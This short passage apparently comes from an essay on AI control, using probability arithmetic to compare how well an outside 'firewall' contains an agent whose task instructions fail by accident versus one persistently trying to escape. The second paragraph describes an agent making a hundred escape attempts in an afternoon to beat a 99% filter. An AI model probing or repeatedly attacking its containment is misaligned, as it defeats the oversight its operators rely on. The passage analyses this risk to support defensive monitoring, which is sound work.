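
An agent's charge can fail by accident even if the agent is disposed to keep it, so adding an outside limit makes sense. Suppose a badly worded charge leaves a 0.1% chance of escape per step, and a firewall is added that blocks 99% of attempts. If a blocked attempt leaves the agent unchanged, the chance of escape falls to 0.001% per step, and about 99% of agents remain bound after 1,000 steps, compared with 37% without the firewall.

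The same firewall is much less effective against an agent that is looking for a way out. A persistent planner with no acceptable schedule might make 100 different attempts in an afternoon, and a firewall that stops each one with 99% probability has only a 37% chance of stopping them all. The early failed attempts would give the firm some warning if somebody reads the alerts.
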